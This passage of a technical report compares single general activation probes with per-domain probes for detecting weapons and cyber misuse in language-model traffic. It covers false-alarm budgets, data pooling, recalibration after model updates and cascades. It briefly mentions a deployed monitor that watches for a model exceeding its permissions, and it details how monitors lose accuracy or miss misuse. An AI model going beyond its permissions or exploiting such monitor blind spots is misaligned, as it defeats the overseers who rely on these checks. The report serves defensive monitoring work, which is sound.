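The companies have published no comparison that settles whether one general probe works better than separate ones. Cunningham and colleagues tested different layers, training methods and combinations of classifiers, but only on CBRN misuse. Kramár and colleagues compared many designs for detecting cyber misuse. Neither group reports trying a single probe for both. A company could run a combined probe in shadow mode alongside its existing ones, set both designs to flag the same share of traffic, and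 have specialists review the exchanges that only one of them flagged. Companies may already have done this without reporting it, since they rarely publish the alternatives they reject.

As of October 2026, none of the three companies appears to have described a deployed activation probe that covers both weapons and cyber misuse. Anthropic's cyber classifiers exclude online fraud and scams that don't involve hacking, and Anthropic uses separate classifiers for some of the excluded activities.

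The nearest thing to a counterexample is a monitor that OpenAI is deploying with Astra. Its classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorized behaviour in all kinds of tasks. If they pause a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before it continues. Elsewhere, such as in software built on OpenAI's API, the task stops. This monitor is general, but it looks for a model exceeding its permissions rather than a user seeking help with harm. One definition of "unauthorized" may work across many fields, but the rules for legitimate biology and legitimate hacking have little in common.

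## False alarms, upkeep and combined designs

A developer who replaces one general probe with six domain probes gives every benign exchange six chances to raise an alarm. The developer also has six thresholds to keep up to date as models, policies and traffic change. The added false alarms and upkeep can cancel out a modest gain in detection, though some combined designs reduce them.

### Sharing one false-alarm budget

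Suppose each of six probes has an FPR of 0.1%, and the system flags an exchange if any of them fires. If their errors are independent, the system flags this share of benign traffic:

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁶ ≈ 0.60%

To hold the total FPR at 0.1%, each of the six probes would need an FPR of 1 − 0.999^(1/6), or about 0.017%, if their errors are independent. The total is lower if the probes tend to make the same mistakes. It is always between the highest single rate and the sum of the six, so six probes with an FPR of 0.1% each have a total between 0.1% and 0.6%. The table shows the result for ten million benign exchanges a day.

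| Design | FPR of each probe | Total FPR | Exchanges wrongly flagged per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general probe | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| Six probes with identical errors | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| Six probes with independent errors | 0.1% | 0.60% | 59,850 |
| Six probes whose errors never coincide | 0.1% | 0.6% | 60,000 |
| Six independent probes, stricter thresholds | 0.017% | 0.1% | 10,000 |

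At rates this low, independent errors produce a combined false-alarm rate almost as high as the upper limit, which is reached when errors never coincide. Domain probes probably come close to this limit if a biology probe mostly flags biologists and a cyber probe mostly flags engineers. But role-play or unusual formatting might set off several probes at once. A developer can measure the overlap by running all the probes on the same benign traffic.

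A stricter threshold also misses more misuse. Suppose benign and harmful scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, and a domain probe puts their averages four standard deviations apart. The probe would catch 82% of misuse at an FPR of 0.1%, but only 66% at 0.017%. A general probe could use the whole 0.1% budget, so it would match that 66% with a gap of 3.5 standard deviations.

This narrows the advantage of domain probes in the earlier example, where the harm directions for biology, chemistry and cyber had a cosine of 0.6 and a general probe kept 86% of the gap in each field. If the full gap is four standard deviations, the general probe catches 63% of misuse at an FPR of 0.1%. Three domain probes with a combined FPR of 0.1% each run at about 0.033% and catch 72%. Their lead is therefore 9 percentage points, compared with 19 if each ran at 0.1%.

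The developer can divide the false-alarm budget unequally between fields. If allowing one more false alarm per thousand exchanges would catch 20 more cyber attacks a day but only two more chemistry cases of similar severity, cyber should get more of the budget. The split is best when moving a little of the budget from one field to another would not prevent more harm.

Very strict thresholds are also harder to check. By Gao's formula, this takes at least 2,995 benign examples for a limit of 0.1% and about 18,000 for 0.017%, although all six probes can use the same sample.

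If a flag only sends an exchange to a second classifier, the acceptable number of flags depends mainly on the available computing power. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues tested escalated 5.5% of traffic. Six independent probes with that rate would together escalate 29%, so the second classifier would have to process about five times as many exchanges.

### When pooling data from several fields helps

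A general probe is trained on examples from every field, which helps most when each field has few. But it learns an average of the fields' directions, which may not suit any single field. For mean-difference directions, we can calculate when the benefit of the extra data outweighs the harm from this mismatch.

Suppose there are K fields, each with n harmful and n benign training examples. Let δₖ be the direction that unlimited data would give for field k. With n examples of each kind, the estimate differs from δₖ by a random error whose expected squared length is τ²/n, where τ² is the variance of a harmful example's activations plus that of a benign example's, summed over all coordinates.

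The pooled direction is the average of the K estimates. Averaging divides the expected squared error by K, but leaves the gap g between δₖ and the average of all the true directions. The two designs therefore have these expected squared distances from δₖ:

domain probe: τ²/n

pooled probe: g² + τ²/(Kn)

The pooled direction is closer when

g² < (τ²/n)(1 − 1/K)

With τ² = 100, K = 4 and g² = 0.5, the two designs tie at n = 150.

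| Examples of each kind per field | Domain probe's squared error | Pooled probe's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 150 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 600 | 0.17 | 0.54 |

More data keeps improving the domain probe, while the pooled probe's error can't fall below 0.5.

The number of fields drops out if all the true directions have the same length L and every pair has the same cosine c. The gap is then g² = L²(1 − c)(1 − 1/K), and the tie comes at

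n = τ² / (L²(1 − c))

Raising the cosine from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore makes pooling worthwhile for up to four times as many examples per field.

The calculation assumes that every field has the same amount of data and the same noise, that the labels are correct and that the fields' random errors are independent. The errors aren't independent if all the fields share one benign set, because pooling the fields doesn't reduce the error in that set's average. If harmful and benign examples contribute equally to τ², sharing a benign set lowers the tie in the example from 150 to 75.

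Squared distance is also only a rough guide to detection, because two errors of the same length can have different effects. An error along a direction in which benign activations vary a lot adds more scatter to the scores. The formula is only approximate for probes fitted by other methods, such as logistic regression.

A developer can do better than either extreme by mixing the two directions. The mixture with the lowest expected error gives the pooled direction a weight of

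λ = A / (A + g²), with A = (τ²/n)(1 − 1/K)

and gives the rest to the domain direction. At the tie, λ is one half and the squared error is 0.42, compared with 0.67 for either direction alone. McKenzie and colleagues found something similar when they trained a broad probe further on examples from a narrower setting, which worked better than using the narrow examples alone.

The value of τ² for real misuse data is unknown, and the point at which extra data stops helping varies widely. On AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, which are easy to separate, Llorente-Saguer's mean-difference directions stopped improving at 50 examples of each kind, which suggests that pooling would help little beyond that point. Wu and Wei needed far more labels for closely matched pairs, so pooling might remain useful at much larger sample sizes for realistic requests.

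### A handful of harmful examples

A developer may have thousands of benign examples in a field and fewer than ten confirmed cases of misuse. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested probes in this situation on detecting spam email with Gemma 2 9B and dishonest answers from Llama 3.3 70B. They compared balanced training sets with sets that kept the same few positive examples (spam or dishonest answers) and added 1,750 negative ones for spam and 340 for honesty.

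With one to ten positive examples, the larger sets raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on both tasks. At an FPR of 1%, the TPR rose by 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the effect on AUROC almost disappeared.

The formula gives one reason. With separate numbers of harmful and benign examples, the squared error of a mean-difference direction is

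τ_h²/n_h + τ_b²/n_b

where the subscripts mark the harmful and benign parts. Suppose both variances are 50. Five examples of each kind give an error of 20, and adding 1,745 benign examples cuts it to about 10. With 100 harmful examples, the same benign set reduces the error only from 1.0 to 0.53, a similar proportion but a much smaller amount.

Pooling can help more when harmful examples are scarce. If four fields each had five harmful examples, plenty of benign ones and the same gap of g² = 0.5, the pooled direction would have a squared error of about 3, compared with 10 for each domain direction. A general probe is therefore a good starting point for a new field with only a few known cases.

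Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write new spam messages based on the real ones. Adding a moderate number improved the best probes about as much as doubling the real examples would have. Adding 10 or 20 times as many made the probes worse, perhaps because they learned the generator's style. A manual check found that some of the messages were very similar.

These results may not carry over to misuse. Spam is easy for a language model to recognize, and when the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages instead of email, extra negative examples slightly lowered the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

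### Moving a probe to a new model version

A probe is fitted to one model's activations, so it could become inaccurate with every new version. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions on four small base models, which only predict text, and applied them to the instruction-tuned versions. The table compares the TPR of these transferred directions with that of directions fitted on the instruction-tuned models, both at an FPR of 1%.

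| Model family | Rotation of the harm direction | TPR, new direction | TPR, transferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 64.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 82.1% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 82.7% | 75.4% |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 75.1% | 17.5% |

Three of the four directions transferred fairly well. The Gemma-3 direction missed most harmful prompts, even though its AUROC was 0.922. A new threshold would not have fixed this, because the threshold was already set to give a 1% FPR on the new model. A direction fitted on the new model worked well, so the model still represented the difference between harmful and benign prompts, but along a different direction.

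Tsatsos found smaller rotations, between 17° and 35°, in larger models. Each of the four base models had two successors, an instruction-tuned version and a reasoning model trained on text from DeepSeek-R1. The probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by −0.011 to +0.027. But on the reasoning models, the probes flagged 38–68% of harmless but alarming-sounding OR-Bench prompts, up from 29–42%.

Fine-tuning hurt probe performance more in Duan (2026), *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, which trained four kinds of probe on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then changed the models in twelve ways. Fine-tuning lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of tests, while storing the weights at lower precision did so in only 1% to 3%. The two studies may differ partly because Duan tested six fixed layers and read a single token, whereas Llorente-Saguer and Tsatsos selected layers that worked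 well and combined several tokens.

The probes also failed at different rates. Across all the updates, Duan recorded a drop of at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for privacy probes, 36% for general harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes conversations and 8% for requests that a model should refuse. Domain probes could therefore lose accuracy at different rates, and a developer would have to test each one. But a general probe could also get worse in just one field, so it too needs testing in every field.

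A probe can keep its AUROC after a model update and still need a new threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds at an FPR of 1% and kept both probe and threshold fixed across 16 public model updates. The FPR at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and, in the worst case, rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. No probe's AUROC changed by more than 0.006. In one test, an update of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the FPR fell by at least half, and the probe caught 37% of harmful prompts, down from 74%.

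A small shift in scores can cause this. For normally distributed scores, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the benign average gives an FPR of 1%. If an update raises every score by half a standard deviation, the FPR rises to 3.4% but the ranking stays the same.

Shire and Kim propose a check based on this calculation. The developer runs stored benign prompts through the new model, measures the mean and spread of their scores, and estimates the new FPR. In the first phase of Shire and Kim's tests, which covered many layers, the check detected 92% of the cases where the FPR had at least doubled or halved, and gave false warnings in 10% of the others. A check based only on a fall in AUROC detected 2% of the cases where the FPR had changed that much.

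The developer can easily fix this by choosing a new threshold from the same benign prompts, without labelling anything new. Doing so brought the average FPR to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the first phase. The fix works only if the stored prompts still resemble current traffic. Six domain probes can share these prompts, and setting six new thresholds takes hardly more work than setting one.

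If the ranking has also become worse, the developer can try to realign the activations. Duan's method runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and leaves the probe unchanged. It repaired all 111 failures in a targeted test, though by a lenient standard. According to Shire and Kim, a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. Domain probes that read the same layer could all use one map.

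Realignment doesn't remove the need for a new threshold. Shire and Kim fitted maps by ridge regression, and the false positive rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes that compare an activation with those of a fixed set of reference prompts, called anchors. If an update rotates all the activations together, the angles between them stay the same, so a probe based on those angles wouldn't need retraining. Shire and Kim report that the AUROC of probes of this type that combine several layers changed less after updates to Qwen2.5 models. These probes would still need a threshold check.

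### Changes in policy, fields and traffic

A new model affects both designs in much the same way, but a policy change in one field requires more testing with a general probe. For example, when Anthropic began to let some models search source code for flaws, the correct labels for some cyber requests changed. With domain probes, a developer would relabel the affected examples, then retrain and retest only the cyber probe. A general probe needs the same relabelling, but retraining it can also change its scores for biology and chemistry, so the developer has to retest every field.

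If six policies each change twice a year, domain probes need 12 single-field tests, while a general probe needs 72 because each change requires retesting all six fields. These automated tests are cheap, but having experts review the borderline cases is expensive.

Training is usually a small part of the cost. Llorente-Saguer could fit a mean-difference direction in under a millisecond once the activations were stored. More elaborate probes take longer to train. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs from 100 random starting points and kept the best result. Adding very long prompts to the training data made training 22 times as expensive, which would make frequent retraining less attractive for both a general probe and separate probes.

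Adding a new field is easier with domain probes because the existing probes can stay as they are, though their thresholds may have to change. Adding a seventh independent probe while keeping the total FPR at 0.1% would lower each probe's share from 0.017% to 0.014%. A general probe may offer some protection in the new field before anyone has collected examples, but its developer won't know how much without testing it there.

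Some requests combine two fields, such as breaking into a laboratory's computers to steal restricted data on a pathogen. The biology and cyber probes might each give such a request only a moderately high score. Suppose their scores on benign requests are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. To hold the total false positive rate at 0.1%, a system that flags on either score needs a threshold of 3.29 for each, while a system that adds the scores needs a threshold of 4.37 for the sum.

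| Biology score | Cyber score | Either score above 3.29 | Sum above 4.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | Missed | Flagged |
| 3.5 | 0 | Flagged | Missed |

Adding the separate probes' scores helps catch harmful requests that mix fields, but makes those in a single field harder to catch. A general probe could learn to combine evidence similarly if its training data included mixed requests. With either design, the developer first has to decide which field's policy applies to a mixed request. This decision also matters for users with approved access to only one field.

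A change in traffic may require new thresholds even if the model and policies stay the same. If a general probe starts to flag too many chemists, raising its single threshold lets through more misuse in every field. A developer with domain probes can raise only the chemistry threshold.

| Event | One general probe | Domain probes |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Set one new threshold, test every field, and realign or retrain the probe if ranking has got worse | Set every threshold again, test every field, and realign or retrain only the probes that rank worse |
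| Policy change in one field | Relabel that field, retrain the probe, retest every field | Relabel that field, then retrain and retest its probe |
| New field | Label new examples, retrain the probe, retest every field | Label new examples, train one probe, check the total FPR |
| Requests that span two fields | Label mixed examples, retrain the probe, retest every field | Label mixed examples, then retrain the affected probes or change how their scores combine |
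| Change in traffic | Set one new threshold, which affects every field | Set new thresholds for the affected fields |

### Prompted probes and cascades

Developers have options besides one probe or several independent ones. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested asking one model a different question for each category. They added a question after a passage of text, such as whether the passage contained violence, and trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token, just before the model would answer.

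The tests used GPT-4o and covered harassment, violence, factual errors and the sentiment of film reviews. Prompted probes did better than ordinary last-token probes, particularly with few training examples. They also generalized well from English to other languages. Asking the model directly for a yes or no worked well without any training, but probes did better once they had enough data.

If the question comes before the passage, the model has to reread the whole passage for each category, but if it comes only at the end, the model can read the passage once and reuse the result. For a 3,000-token conversation with six categories and 40-token questions, that means processing 3,000 + 6 × 40 = 3,240 extra tokens instead of more than 18,000. Putting the question only at the end was almost as accurate.

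Even so, this roughly doubles the amount of text that the model has to process, while an ordinary probe adds almost no processing. A developer might therefore use prompted probes only on exchanges that an ordinary probe has flagged, or for a new field with few examples. Tillman and Mossing did not test biology, chemistry or cyber misuse. Their test sets for harassment and violence had 373 and 300 negative examples, too few to measure an FPR of 0.1%.

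Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade for detecting cyber misuse that used two thresholds for the probe's score. The system allowed requests that scored below the lower threshold and flagged those that scored above the upper one. It sent the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which made the final decision.

Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper setting also beat Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. Past some point, sending more cases to Flash increased the error. These gains may be smaller in practice, because the error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, and the researchers drew the cost curve by varying the thresholds on the test data.

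McKenzie and colleagues used a different rule for their high-stakes cascade, sending the cases with scores closest to the median to a language model and averaging the two scores. This worked better than either detector alone with the same amount of compute. Half of their test examples were high-stakes, so the median was close to the boundary between high-stakes and other examples. In real traffic, where misuse is rare, the median exchange is almost certainly harmless, so a developer would need another way to choose uncertain cases.

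A cascade can combine domain probes with one general language model. In Mariaccia and colleagues' tests, general-purpose models detected weapons and malware requests about equally well, so one model could check whatever the probes flag in every field. The probes could then have looser thresholds, because most of their false alarms would use extra computing time without affecting users.

The number of false alarms left depends on which exchanges the probes escalate. Six probes that each wrongly flag 1% of benign exchanges would send at most 600,000 out of ten million to the language model. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding requests and 14% of benign security requests. If the escalated exchanges resembled the ordinary coding requests, about 1,800 false alarms would remain. If they resembled the security requests, about 84,000 would remain,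 or 0.84% of all traffic. A developer should therefore test the language model on exchanges that the probes have flagged.

### Combining domain and general probes

Other combinations are proposals without test results. Kramár, He, Cunningham and their colleagues published detailed results for weapons or cyber probes but did not compare the combinations below.

The simplest combined design uses the highest of the domain scores. The raw scores may not be comparable, since benign biology requests could average 2 on one probe while benign cyber requests average −6 on another. The developer would therefore first convert each score to the share of benign exchanges that score at least as high. If a request scores higher than all but 0.02% of benign traffic on one probe and all but 3% on another, the system uses the smaller share, 0.02%. The developer then has only one threshold to set, but this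 design has the same problems with false alarms and mixed requests as separate thresholds.

Another option is a small network that all fields share, with a separate output for each. If h(x) is the vector that the network computes from the activations, the score for field k is

scoreₖ = (w₀ + vₖ)·h(x) + bₖ

All fields share the weights w₀, while each field has its own vₖ and bₖ. During training, the developer can penalize the length of each vₖ. A very large penalty leaves only the shared direction, while no penalty lets each field have its own. Intermediate penalties work much like the mixture of pooled and domain directions, so this design should suit fields with little data. The network could also take several kinds of activation as input, since the best source may differ by field.

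This could also make upkeep easier. After a policy change in cyber, the developer could keep h and w₀ fixed and retrain only the cyber output, leaving the biology and chemistry scores unchanged. But if the shared network hasn't learned a distinction that the new policy requires, the developer would have to retrain it and retest every field.

A developer could also use a general probe as a first filter and run domain probes only on what it flags. If the general probe flags 5% of benign traffic and the domain probes together flag 2% of those exchanges, the total FPR is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%. The domain probes can use much looser thresholds than they could on all traffic, but they have to distinguish misuse from the benign exchanges that score highest on the general probe.

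In this arrangement, the domain probes can't catch misuse that the general probe misses. If the general probe catches 95% of biological misuse but only 60% of cyber misuse, and the domain probes catch 90% of what reaches them, the system catches about 86% of biological misuse and 54% of cyber misuse. Filtering first also saves almost no computation, because the domain probes need so little that they could run on every exchange. The developer could instead train a small classifier on both the general and domain scores, so that a high cyber score would count even when the general score is low.
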